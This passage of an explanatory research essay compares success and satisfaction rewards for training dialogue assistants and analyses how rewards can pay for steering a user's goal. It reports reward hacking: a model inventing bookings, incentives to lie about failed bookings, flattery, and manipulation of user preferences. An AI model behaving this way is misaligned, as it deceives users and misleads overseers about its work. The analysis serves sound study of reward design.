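Task success (S) is 1 if the system gave the right result and 0 otherwise. The experiments compared the two rewards in six domains at three levels of speech recognition error, for 18 comparisons in total. Systems trained on quality had higher estimated quality than those trained on success in all 18. Their success rate was significantly lower in four, including Cambridge hotels with 15% errors, where it was 66%, compared with 79% for the system trained on success. In the other 14, success rates did not differ significantly.

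Ultes and colleagues also trained the restaurant system on calls with people they had hired. The success reward, the quality reward and a reward based on the callers' own ratings all led to similar success rates. In one call, the caller asked for expensive European food, and the system trained on success asked for the price range three times before naming a restaurant. The call counted as a success, although its estimated quality was 1 out of 5. The systems trained on quality repeated themselves less.

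These results are much more favourable to satisfaction rewards than Williams and colleagues' experiments, in which a language model learned to invent bookings. Much of the difference is probably because a telephone system with 16 to 25 possible actions can't flatter a caller or make up an excuse. The quality estimate also ignored the content of the system's messages, so persuasive wording couldn't have raised it.

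### A weighted sum or a gate

If each reward misses something, a natural step is to combine them. Ultes and Maier (2021), in *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction*, tried two ways of doing this. A weighted sum adds the rewards. A gate counts satisfaction only when the task succeeded. With S for success, U for satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the formulas (leaving out the charge for each turn) are

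weighted sum = 0.6 × S + 0.4 × U

gate = S × (0.6 + 0.4 × U)

The table applies them to four ways in which a flight booking might end, with made-up satisfaction ratings.

| Ending | S | U | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booked smoothly | 1 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Booked after the same question three times | 1 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Not booked, and the assistant admits it | 0 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 |
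| Not booked, but the assistant reports a booking | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0 |

Both formulas give a smooth booking a higher reward than an irritating one. The weighted sum also gives a lie a reward 0.28 higher than an honest report of failure, while the gate gives both 0.

Reducing the weight on satisfaction may not solve this problem. Suppose all eight attempts at a booking fail, and the assistant lies about four and reports four honestly. Under the group comparison used in MUA-RL, the weighted sum gives the lies an advantage of +1 and the honest reports −1. With a weight of 0.01 on satisfaction instead of 0.4, the advantages would be the same, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks along with the weight. The weight matters only in groups where some attempts succeed. An assistant would therefore learn to lie mainly from tasks it can't do. Hindsight ratings, as in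 RLHS, would remove most of this incentive.

When every attempt fails, the gate makes every reward 0, so the assistant learns nothing about how to break bad news or suggest an alternative. The gate also lets the assistant trade some success for satisfaction. An assistant that succeeds 80% of the time with a satisfaction of 0.5 averages a reward of 0.64, while one that succeeds 70% of the time with a satisfaction of 0.9 averages 0.67. And if the check wrongly fails an assistant for showing a draft before sending it, the gate discards the user's approval.

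Ultes and Maier trained a restaurant system with both formulas, using fairly uncooperative simulated callers and a 15% recognition error rate. With the weighted sum, moving all the weight from quality to success raised the success rate from 78% to 90% and lowered the average estimated quality from 2.58 to 1.96. They recommend a weight of 0.6 on success as a compromise. At that weight, both formulas gave a success rate of 88%, and quality was 2.34 with the sum and 2.54 with the gate.

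They suggest that the gate improved quality by removing the noise of failed calls, but the experiment doesn't establish that the gate is better. When all the weight is on success, the two formulas are identical, yet the gap in quality was even larger (1.96 against 2.31). Something other than the formula must therefore be able to produce differences of this size.

The weights also changed how the system behaved. It confirmed what it had heard more often when quality had more weight ("You are looking for an international venue, right?"), and often asked for the next detail instead when success had more weight. Ultes and Maier conclude that confirmations increase satisfaction. That may be true, but one of the estimator's 16 features is whether the system has just asked for a confirmation, so the system may only have learned that confirmations raise the estimated quality.

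PPP's reward is a sum that works much like a gate. During training, Sun and colleagues limit the total to between 0 and 1, so a failed attempt earns between 0 and 0.10, the most that the two small bonuses can add. Leaving the bonuses aside, a question with a 0.5 penalty halves the reward for a complete success, so asking it raises the expected reward only if it more than doubles the chance of succeeding. PPP also has no general satisfaction rating that a false report could raise. It rewards easy questions and respecting a stated preference, and an assistant can't earn either reward by claiming to have fixed a bug.

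### From simulated users to people

Most of these assistants practised on simulated users, so they may have learned habits that work only on a simulator. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in the 165 tasks of τ-bench.

The simulators were too cooperative. They gave complete information early, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly changed course when the assistant made a mistake, whereas people would object. The assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Simulated ratings were also too generous, and the overall scores GPT-5.1 gave were too high by 18% of the scale. The participants were paid to follow a script,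 so customers with their own money at stake might differ from the simulators even more.

An assistant trained on task success mainly learns to ask for the information it needs, but it has less reason to ask when simulated users volunteer too much. *UserProxyBench* (2026) paired one unchanged assistant with seven simulators. In successful conversations, the assistant made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when simulated users disclosed too much, and it still got full reward. Training on such conversations would presumably reinforce asking less, though the benchmark doesn't include a training experiment.

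Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tested trained assistants on simulated users who were harder to understand. They gave each sentence in the user's replies a 40% chance of being replaced with a marker meaning "inaudible". The simulator received no information about which sentences were replaced. The success rate of an assistant trained with complete replies fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on retail tasks and from 85.5% to 74.6% on booking tasks. It still did better than the untrained model, which scored 32.0% and 69.0% under the same conditions, so much of what it had learned carried over.

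Training with incomplete replies did not reliably improve the assistant's performance. Telling the assistant that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a gap, but its success rate on booking tasks hardly changed. Asking once at the right moment helped far more than asking after every gap. However, the assistant was poor at recognising that moment, and it listed as missing about half of the details it had already received.

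The final score is too imprecise to teach this well, because every message gets the same score. Bao and colleagues had the assistant write down what it knew and what it still needed before each action. They then assigned credit to individual actions by comparing actions from different attempts that had reached the same point. With this method and a short round of imitation training, a smaller model's success rate on booking tasks with missing sentences rose from 72.0% to 76.8%.

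Tests with people have had mixed results. In Suh and colleagues' study, people saw no improvement in an assistant trained with a model role-playing a user, although the score judges gave it with that simulator had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The same assistant scored only 72.9 with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages. An assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5 with that simulator and 88.7 with the role-playing one, which it hadn't been trained with. Using a larger model as the simulator helped only when the simulator was fine-tuned.

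The choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing and made no significant difference for maths and coding, probably because neither kind of training improved the assistant's ability to solve problems. The rewards came from judges, so the study doesn't directly test task success as a reward.

Two other findings complicate the case for fine-tuned simulators. On Zhou and colleagues' index, specialised simulators scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the ordinary models. The index's tasks require a simulated customer to follow detailed instructions, which may be harder for a small model trained to imitate casual chat. COLLABLLM also improved people's satisfaction even though an ordinary model had played the users in its training. Suh and colleagues followed the same study design but used a different assistant, reward and training method, so comparing the two studies doesn't show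 when a role-playing simulator is good enough.

PPP's gains in simulation also partly carried over to real people. Thirty-three people with programming experience worked with the PPP agent, the original model or GPT-5. The PPP agent averaged a rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original and 3.79 for GPT-5. It resolved about as many problems as the original (71% against 70%), so its higher rating probably reflects how it interacted with people. But participants found it asked more high-effort questions than the other two, though these had stayed rare in simulation. Some complained that it went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail.

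A cheaper test is to pair a trained assistant with a simulator it hasn't practised on. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, this test correctly identified the assistant that people preferred. But it also showed a 12-point gain over the untrained model for the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator, which the human participants did not notice.

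## Which tasks have outcomes that can be checked

Researchers have mostly trained assistants for task success on booking flights, handling refunds, writing code and solving maths problems, because a program can check the results. But people also ask assistants for a wedding speech, a diet plan, or company on a bad evening. The table sorts tasks by the outcome that matters to the user.

| Outcome | Example | What a check needs |
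|---|---|---|
| A formal result | Repair a program or prove a lemma | Tests or a proof checker, and a precise statement of what the user meant |
| A changed record | Get a refund for a broken kettle | Access to the shop's records, and whether the customer wanted money or store credit |
| An answer with a reference | Find the year a law took effect | A trusted answer, and certainty about which law the user meant |
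| An effect that appears later | Lower a user's blood pressure | Measurements weeks or months later, and an estimate of what would have happened anyway |
| The user's own judgement | Write a poem for a friend or console someone after a break-up | The user's opinion |

One task can belong in several rows. A program can check a job application letter against the applicant's CV. But the interview comes weeks later, if at all, and only the applicant can judge whether the letter sounds like them. Rewarding only what a program can check would produce accurate letters that might still be dull or unsuccessful.

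The later effects of advice are hard to check even if a developer waits for them, because many other things also affect the outcome. Suppose good advice raises a user's chance of improving from 50% to 60%. A study would need about 390 people with the advice and 390 without it to detect the difference reliably, so one user's improvement is very weak evidence that the advice was good.

The outcome of a poem or a consoling conversation is mostly or entirely the user's opinion of it. A satisfaction rating is therefore the natural measure, though it can still be misleading, for example if the user likes the poem because the assistant praised their taste.

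### How much real use has a checkable outcome

OpenAI and Anthropic publish data on what people use their assistants for, but they don't sort those uses by whether the outcome can be checked. An estimate of how many can be checked therefore has to start from topics and kinds of output.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from individual ChatGPT accounts up to September 2026. Practical advice made up 28.1% of requests, writing 21% and coding help 4.6% (Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026). About one message in five was a request for information (Southern, *ChatGPT Data*, 2026). Multimedia, which includes making and analysing images, accounted for 7.8% (OpenAI, *From asking to doing*, 2026). This leaves about 18% for everything else.

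Coding help has results that can be checked formally, and most requests for information have a reference answer. Writing and multimedia, which together make up 29% of messages, depend mainly on the user's judgement. The effects of practical advice mostly appear later, but this category also includes tutoring, which often has textbook answers. Tutoring made up about 10% of all messages in OpenAI's 2025 study, according to United Nations University's summary. Counting tutoring among the tasks with reference answers would raise their share from 20% to 30% and lower the share of tasks with later effects from 28% to 18%.

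In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted Claude conversations by main output. The figures cover ordinary chats and Cowork, a product for delegating longer tasks. Code and technical work made up about a sixth of conversations, explanations 17%, guidance 11%, and written work such as documents and presentations about a third.

| Outcome | ChatGPT (% of messages) | Claude (% of conversations) |
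|---|---|---|
| Formal result | 5 | 17 |
| Changed record | Not reported | Not reported |
| Answer with a reference | 20–30 | 17 |
| Later effect | 18–28 | 11 |
| User's own judgement | 29 | 33 |
| Not assigned | 18 | 22 |

By this estimate, 25% to 35% of ChatGPT messages and about 34% of Claude conversations have a formal result or a reference answer, but the true shares could be quite different. If half of the requests for information and explanations have no settled answer, and tutoring doesn't count as checkable, the shares fall to 15% for ChatGPT and about 25% for Claude. If everything unassigned is checkable, they could be as high as 53% and 56%.

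Most of this uncertainty comes from matching topics to outcomes. The ChatGPT figures also come from different periods, and "coding help" may not include all technical questions. Automated systems classify the messages, and OpenAI adds random noise to protect privacy (OpenAI, 2026), but errors from the noise are probably small in worldwide totals.

The figures also leave out much of the work that is easiest to check. OpenAI excludes business accounts and its coding agent, Codex, while Anthropic's shares exclude Claude Code. Long technical tasks get little weight because a long conversation counts the same as a short one. Among work conversations with Claude, building an app typically takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and an explanation takes about a fifth as many. One app therefore involves about as much text as 15 explanations.

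Ordinary ChatGPT use seems to be moving towards tasks whose outcomes are harder to check. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests and that advice has overtaken writing. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions is now the most common work use in the United States, at 21.6% of work requests, and that requests for advice at work rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. Many of these decisions can't be judged right or wrong until months later.

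Conversations about relationships, feelings and personal reflections made up 1.9% of the total in OpenAI's 2025 study, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. But ChatGPT has more than a billion users, so that is still a great many conversations, and they include the kind in which Sharma and colleagues most often found a risk of distorting users' beliefs and choices.

### A check needs the goal too

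The same outcome can be a success for one user and a failure for another. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built pairs of scenarios around this fact in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* In one pair, Maya makes the same request both times, asking her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch. In the first version she can attend and only wants him to review a slide, while in the second she can't attend and needs him to present. If Leo offers to present without asking what she needs, his offer is wrong in the first version and right in the second.

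In the notation S(w, g), the state of the world w is the same but the goal g differs. Laboratory studies avoid this difficulty by assigning the goal, as τ-bench does. A real customer states only part of the goal in the request and may not have decided the rest. The estimate of about a third therefore covers tasks that someone could check if they knew exactly what the user wanted.

Even large studies of real use have to guess whether tasks succeeded. For its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) measured Claude's success by asking Claude questions about the transcripts. A transcript may leave out both the user's full goal and what happened afterwards.

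In *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (2013), Gašić, Breslin and colleagues at Cambridge trained a telephone system on people instead of simulated callers. They paid people to call the system, which recommended restaurants. Each caller had a written task, such as finding a cheap restaurant in the north of the city and getting its phone number. A program could compare the recommendation with the task.

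But some callers misread or forgot their task. If a caller asked for an expensive restaurant by mistake and got one, the program counted the call as a failure, even though the system had done what the caller asked. So the researchers also asked callers whether the call had succeeded, and trained only on calls where the caller's answer matched the program's result. This filter still requires a written task, which ordinary callers don't have.

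In *Learning from Real Users*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) tried to predict whether a call had succeeded without knowing the caller's task. They trained neural networks to recognise success from the course of a call, using simulated callers whose goals they knew. A system trained on these predictions did at least as well with paid callers as one trained with knowledge of their tasks. However, the networks had learned from simulated callers, who may behave differently from real ones.

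Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) removed the need for simulated examples in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*. Their statistical model estimates the probability that a call succeeded and how uncertain that estimate is. When the uncertainty is high, the system asks the caller whether it succeeded, and the model learns from the answer while allowing for the answer being wrong. Otherwise, the system uses the estimate as its reward. As a result, callers had to answer far fewer questions.

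The reward was still called task success, but it now came from callers' opinions. "Did you get what you wanted?" is a better question than "How satisfied are you?" because it directs attention away from the system's manner, but it doesn't give callers any more information. Someone who hears the name of a restaurant can't tell whether it is really cheap, and the users in Williams and colleagues' experiment who received false booking reports would presumably have answered yes.

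### Checklists from old conversations

A language model can also work out the user's goal. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from thousands of artificial conversations between a user and an assistant with software tools. For each user message, GPT-5 infers what the user wanted and writes a list of yes-or-no questions about what the assistant should do. The questions for each message have weights that add up to 1. This costs about $0.10 per conversation, far less than writing a new test by hand.

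In one example, a user considering a van has a payment limit of $500 and also wants a social media caption. The payment turns out to exceed the limit. One checklist question, with a weight of 0.2, is whether the assistant suggests a way to lower the cost, such as a cheaper van or a longer loan, instead of writing the caption.

During training, the new assistant receives the same user messages, and a smaller language model judges which questions it satisfies. The reward for the conversation is

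R = average over the user's messages of (total weight of the satisfied questions)

A language model also makes up the tools' output whenever the assistant does something that isn't in the original conversation, so the researchers could train with about 5,000 tools without building any of them.

Despite the artificial setup, training with the checklist reward raised average success on τ²-bench, which checks outcomes, from 18.6% to 26.8%. Training the same model to imitate the conversations, without the checklist reward, left it at 18.4%. Most of the improvement was on retail tasks, where success rose from 18.4% to 36.4%, while success on airline tasks rose only from 25.5% to 27.0%. Rewards based on judges' answers to specific questions can evidently teach an assistant skills that also help it pass real outcome checks.

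CM2 again relies on subjective judgments, but not the user's. GPT-5 infers what the user wanted, and the judge decides whether the assistant provided it. Neither judgment depends on how pleased the user is, so flattery should not raise the reward unless it sways the judge. The judge also has less room for error when answering narrow questions than when giving an overall score.

The inferred goal is less reliable because GPT-5 bases the checklist on the original assistant's replies as well as the user's messages, so it can mistake what that assistant did for what the user wanted. The van buyer may have wanted to know only whether the payment was within the limit, but an assistant that answered only that would lose points for not suggesting alternatives.

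CM2 also can't properly reward a clarifying question that the original assistant didn't ask, because the user's next message is fixed and won't answer it. If the assistant asks a question instead of completing a step the checklist requires, the conversation ends. These limits remove much of the advantage of scoring whole conversations.

### Rubrics for advice

A rubric is a similar list of criteria, usually for a single answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions. A language model wrote the criteria for each question using a reference answer, and marked some as essential and others as optional. An LLM judge then scored the answer from the model being trained against these criteria.

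Rubrics can catch omissions that a check for false statements would miss. For the transplant patient in Williams and colleagues' experiment, a rubric could require the answer to mention organ rejection. A grader could then penalise the omission without waiting weeks to find out what happened to the patient.

But the rubric replaces the later effect with an expert's prediction of what will help. This is often a good substitute, as doctors know a lot about missed doses, but it is still an opinion about the outcome. The rubric's usefulness also depends on its criteria. A judge can check whether an answer "states the risk of rejection", but to score "shows empathy" the judge has to guess how the patient would feel, so that score is effectively a satisfaction rating.

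Gunjal and colleagues report that training with rubrics gave scores up to about 30% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, than training with a judge that gave a single overall mark. HealthBench also uses rubrics, which doctors wrote and an LLM judge applies. The result is good evidence that the model learned to include what doctors look for, but it doesn't show that patients would be healthier.

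### Emotion scores

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) apply the word "verifiable" to feelings in *RLVER*, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. A language model plays a user with a personality, a problem, and a hidden intention, such as wanting someone to listen. After each of the assistant's messages, the model playing the user reasons about how this user would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the conversation.

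The simulator follows a fixed procedure and gives reasons for each change, so a researcher can trace how it reached a score. That makes the score more consistent than a casual rating. But the score is still an estimated satisfaction reward, because there is no external fact or real person's feelings to check it against.

That may be the right thing to reward for someone who wants comfort, but the name could lead readers to expect protection against the failures of satisfaction ratings. The chef who wanted permission to take heroin would probably have felt better if told it was a great idea. Whether RLVER rewards such a reply depends on how the simulator models him, and the emotion score has no separate term for his health or his promise to his wife.

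Training raised a small model's score on the Sentient Benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100. The benchmark uses the same kind of simulated user as the training, so the gain shows that the model learned to improve simulated users' scores. To find out whether it also comforts people, researchers would need to ask them, preferably both right after the conversation and some time later.

### High ratings for failed plans

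Kang and colleagues had an LLM judge rate how well each conversation achieved its goal and used a separate procedure to verify the result. Their benchmark, from October 2026, has 180 scenarios in which two people have to coordinate, for instance to split a repair bill or find a time to meet. Language models play both people, and each has private information.

After the conversation, each participant separately fills in a form with the agreed plan. A program checks that the forms match and that the plan satisfies both participants' private conditions. An LLM judge then checks that the conversation supports the plan, for example that nobody claimed authority they didn't have. A conversation counts as a verified success only if it passes both checks.

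Across the 13 models tested, 2,806 conversations had a goal rating of at least 8 out of 10, and 1,010 of these (36%) failed verification. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest failure rate, at 16.7%. For Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, 114 of 163 conversations with such ratings failed (69.94%).

Qwen3-8B failed 191 of its 240 conversations (79.6%), and all 49 of its successes had a rating of at least 8. All of its lower-rated conversations therefore failed, but so did most of its highly rated ones. Across all models, 39.6% of conversations failed, compared with 36% of the highly rated ones. The two rates are close because the judge gave about 90% of all conversations a high rating.

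As in GAUGE, the ratings were more informative about models than about single conversations. Across the 13 models, average goal ratings and success rates correlated at about 0.85, or about 0.7 without Qwen3-8B. Even the averages can be misleading, since GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher average rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54) but a success rate of only 52%, compared with 83%.

The ratings behind the 69.94% came from an LLM judge, and the participants were models with assigned goals, so the figure doesn't measure how often satisfied users are wrong about their outcome. Part of the verification also depends on a judge, which can fail a conversation for going in circles or containing stray formatting, even if the plan works. But only 70 of Qwen3-8B's workable plans failed the judge's check, so at least 44 of the 114 highly rated failures (27% of the 163) must have failed the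 program's check. Two experts who reviewed 48 conversations agreed with the program every time and with the judge 82% of the time.

Kang and colleagues also used the checks as a reward, with a weight of 0.8 on the program's result and 0.2 on the judge's. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm used in MUA-RL, raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 20.4% to 26.3%. A new method, which also tests after each message which plan the assistant would record at that point, raised it to 28.3%. The two methods differ by only five of 240 tasks in a single training run, so the new one may not be better. Both raised the average goal rating from 7.47 to 7.83, although the rating wasn't part of the reward.

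The benchmark can check the outcomes of some everyday arrangements that were previously only rated, but its designers had to write down every private condition. They leave out emotional support and other conversations without a definite result. The conditions stay fixed within the scenarios, so if one participant talks the other into paying more than their limit, the plan fails even though both agreed to it.

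## How a success reward can pay for changing the user's goal

An assistant usually raises a task success reward S(w, g) by improving the state of the world w, for instance by finding a better flight. But real users, unlike the simulated users in a benchmark, can change their goal g as they talk, partly because of what the assistant tells them. If success is judged by the goal a user holds at the end, the assistant can also raise its reward by moving g towards something easier.

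The system can earn this reward without a false report. The flight is in the database, the check works as designed, and the user agreed to the flight. The system also doesn't need a plan to manipulate anyone, since training reinforces whatever tends to precede a high score. A chat assistant can influence a user with a few sentences, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that a system that can influence people easily will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward usually depends on what people do.

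### A nonstop flight for under $300

Suppose users ask for a nonstop flight under $300, and such a flight exists 40% of the time. Of these users, 70% would accept one stop, and the assistant can book a one-stop flight 95% of the time.

One assistant searches for a nonstop first and offers a stop only if it finds none. Its average score against the final goal is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.799

Another assistant starts by talking users down, perhaps by remarking that cheap nonstops are hard to find. It searches for a nonstop only for the 30% who refuse:

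0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.785

| | Searches first | Talks users down first |
|---|---|---|
| Users who fly nonstop | 40% | 12% |
| Users who fly with one stop | 39.9% | 66.5% |
| Users who get no flight | 20.1% | 21.5% |
| Score against the final goal | 0.799 | 0.785 |
| Score against the initial goal | 0.40 | 0.12 |

If the assistant tries to persuade users to accept a stop before it searches, 28% of all users (0.7 × 0.4) miss a nonstop that was available, yet the final-goal score falls by only 0.014. The difference comes entirely from users who would accept a stop, who could have had a nonstop, and whose one-stop booking fails (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.05). If one-stop bookings never failed, searching first would not raise the score.

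Many rewards also subtract a penalty for effort, such as searching. If the penalty is c for each search for a nonstop, the assistant that searches first incurs it every time, and the assistant that steers incurs it 30% of the time. Their scores become 0.799 − c and 0.785 − 0.3c, so steering scores higher once c exceeds 0.02. This threshold is the chance that a nonstop exists multiplied by the chance that a one-stop booking fails (0.4 × 0.05). It doesn't depend on how many users give in.

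Researchers have used larger turn penalties than that. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues gave their telephone system 20 points for a successful call and subtracted one for each turn, so the penalty per turn was 0.05 of the success reward. If a proper search took one extra exchange with the user, steering would earn slightly more reward than searching under that penalty. Asking about a stop also takes an exchange, and counting it raises the threshold to about 0.047.

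With the group comparison used in MUA-RL, even a tiny penalty c for the effort of searching could be enough to favor changing the user's goal. Suppose a nonstop flight exists, the user would accept a stop, and four of the eight attempts search while the other four persuade the user to accept a stop. In 81% of such groups (0.95^4), all eight attempts end with a booking, so their rewards differ only by c. After division by the standard deviation, the four that persuaded the user have an advantage of +1 and the four that searched have −1, however small c is. MUA-RL itself had no penalty for effort, so this problem wouldn't have arisen there.

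The example also assumes that an early push persuades the same 70% of users who would accept a stop after a failed search. If the assistant persuaded 73% instead, it would score 0.802 and beat the honest assistant even if searches carried no penalty.

Checking success against the user's initial goal removes the incentive to steer, but it also removes any reward for offering an acceptable alternative. An assistant that gives up when its search finds nothing scores 0.40, the same as one that then offers a flight with a stop, even though that offer gets another 40% of users a flight they are willing to take. If the reward includes any penalty for each message, training will eliminate the offer.

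### Learning a goal while pursuing it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a general account of this problem. They consider an agent that has to find out its goal while it is already acting. At the end there is a history h of everything the agent did and observed, and a learning process gives each possible reward function R a probability based on that history. The agent maximises the average, over possible histories, of

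sum over R of P(R | h) × R(h)

When a success reward checks the result against what the user wants by the end of an episode, it scores the episode against the goal that emerged from that episode.

In the paper's main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which it should be. The parent's answer determines the goal. Success is easier for a banker, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine. Whether the child can exploit this depends on how the parents would answer.

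| The parents' answers | Type of learning process | What asking does |
|---|---|---|
| Both would say banker or both would say doctor, with equal probability | Uninfluenceable | Reveals a fact that was settled beforehand |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | May change the answer, but the child can't predict in which direction |
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | Lets the child choose its goal by choosing a parent |

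A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can learn about but not change. It is riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities, and unriggable otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

In the flight example, the assistant can rig the success check if it uses the user's final goal. If the assistant searches first, 42% of users end up accepting a stop (0.6 × 0.7), compared with 70% if it tries to persuade them to accept one before searching.

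A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a sure loss. Suppose the child loses 1 point under either goal by asking the mother. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet judged by either goal alone, asking the father would have been better. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, and that every riggable process would lead to one if its goals were suitably relabelled. In a conversation, the equivalent is a message that serves only to move the user to another goal and wastes time whichever goal is right.

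The agent may also avoid learning the user's goal. In one simulation, an agent on a small grid can collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Both parents would say doctor if asked, but until the agent asks, the learning process treats the two goals as equally likely. The agent learns to take the money without asking, for an apparent reward of 4.9. Its reward as a doctor is −0.1, when it could have had 0.9 by collecting the stethoscope.

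An assistant could learn to avoid questions for the same reason. If the check counts only the wishes that the user has stated by the end, asking "Do you need to arrive before noon?" can only make the task harder. By contrast, in COLLABLLM and PPP, which taught assistants to ask questions, the simulated user's hidden goal counted whether or not the assistant had asked about it.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process in some ways. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if it wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. A white win and a black win are each still the goal half of the time, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps. Similarly, an assistant could persuade some users to switch from morning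 to evening flights and an equal number to switch from evening to morning, depending on which flight was easier to book for each user. A developer who compared only the overall share of users who wanted each kind of flight before and after would see no change.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. A user who changes their mind during a conversation modifies the process in this way. Developers therefore can't fully protect the goal from the AI's influence without ignoring some sincere changes of mind.

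### Initial, current and final preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the person whose preferences change. The usual model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the world and the person, with probability

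T(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

Each θ also has its own reward function R_θ, so the same action may be bad by the person's earlier standards and good by their later ones. This is called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Deciding which behaviour is best requires first choosing which θ's reward function to use.

In the paper's example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values each showing at −100, but the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each at +100. The table lists scores for three showings, with inaction counted as 0.

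| Preferences used | Formula | Total for three showings |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | sum of R_θ0 over all steps | −300 |
| Current | sum of R_θt, with θ as it is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final | sum of R_θH, with θ as it is at the end | 300 |

If the reward is based on Bob's initial preferences, the system leaves him alone. If it is based on his current preferences, converting him earns more reward than leaving him alone from the third showing onward, and with his final preferences it does so immediately. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to using current preferences. They liken standard training on human feedback to using final preferences, because raters judge a reply after reading it.

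Scoring success against the user's final goal means evaluating the system by the user's final preferences. A click-based reward at least records that Bob disliked the first showing, but a single score for the booking doesn't reflect how the user felt about the persuasion before giving in.

Scoring by the user's initial preferences also causes problems. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it rewards the system for keeping him one, and for pulling him back if he begins to have doubts. It can even reward the system for changing a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. Scoring by his initial preferences rewards the system for pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even though each step as a poet scores −10 by the preferences he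 then has. Such cases matter little for a ten-minute flight booking, but they would matter for an assistant that coaches someone for years.

The length of the scored period also matters. An agent can't learn a kind of influence that takes more steps than its training covers, and a longer period gives it more time to earn reward from the person's new preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for models with two possible preferences and irreversible influence. In these models, scoring each step by the person's preferences at that step favours influence over a long enough period if the long-run average reward after influence exceeds the best average available without it.

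A multi-turn reward therefore has the drawback that it credits a slow campaign of persuasion for its later effects, just as it credits a clarifying question for what happens two messages later. But scoring each reply on its own wouldn't be safe either. Clickbait raises engagement immediately but erodes trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not.

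Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count. Each either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

### When a change of goal is legitimate

No formula of this kind can distinguish good influence from bad by itself. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. If Bob had disliked learning the piano at first but was later glad he had learned, the table would be identical.

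When booking a flight, a user may accept a stop because a proper search found no nonstop, or raise their price limit to $340 after learning what nonstops cost. These are ordinary results of good service. Another user may accept a stop because the assistant said, without searching, that no nonstop was available, or because it mentioned only the advantages of a stop. Each of these bookings scores 1 against the final goal and 0 against the initial one, so neither score distinguishes honest advice from goal steering.

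*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues against treating all influence as suspect, because people often form their preferences during an interaction. It cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. It also cites research in which more people favoured a medical treatment when its results were described as survival rates instead of death rates. "Under $300" may likewise be a guess that the user made before seeing any prices. If so, an assistant that protected the guess from all new information would not help the user.

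Kanwal and Tran instead propose limits on how a system may change a person. Three of them apply directly to the flight:

- Epistemic integrity: the system must not increase the expected error in the factual beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
- Reflective endorsement: by the preferences they hold at the end, the person should not wish that things had gone some other way that was readily available.
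- Bounded influence: the person's preferences must stay within a set distance of where they would have been under a baseline policy, and must not move too fast.

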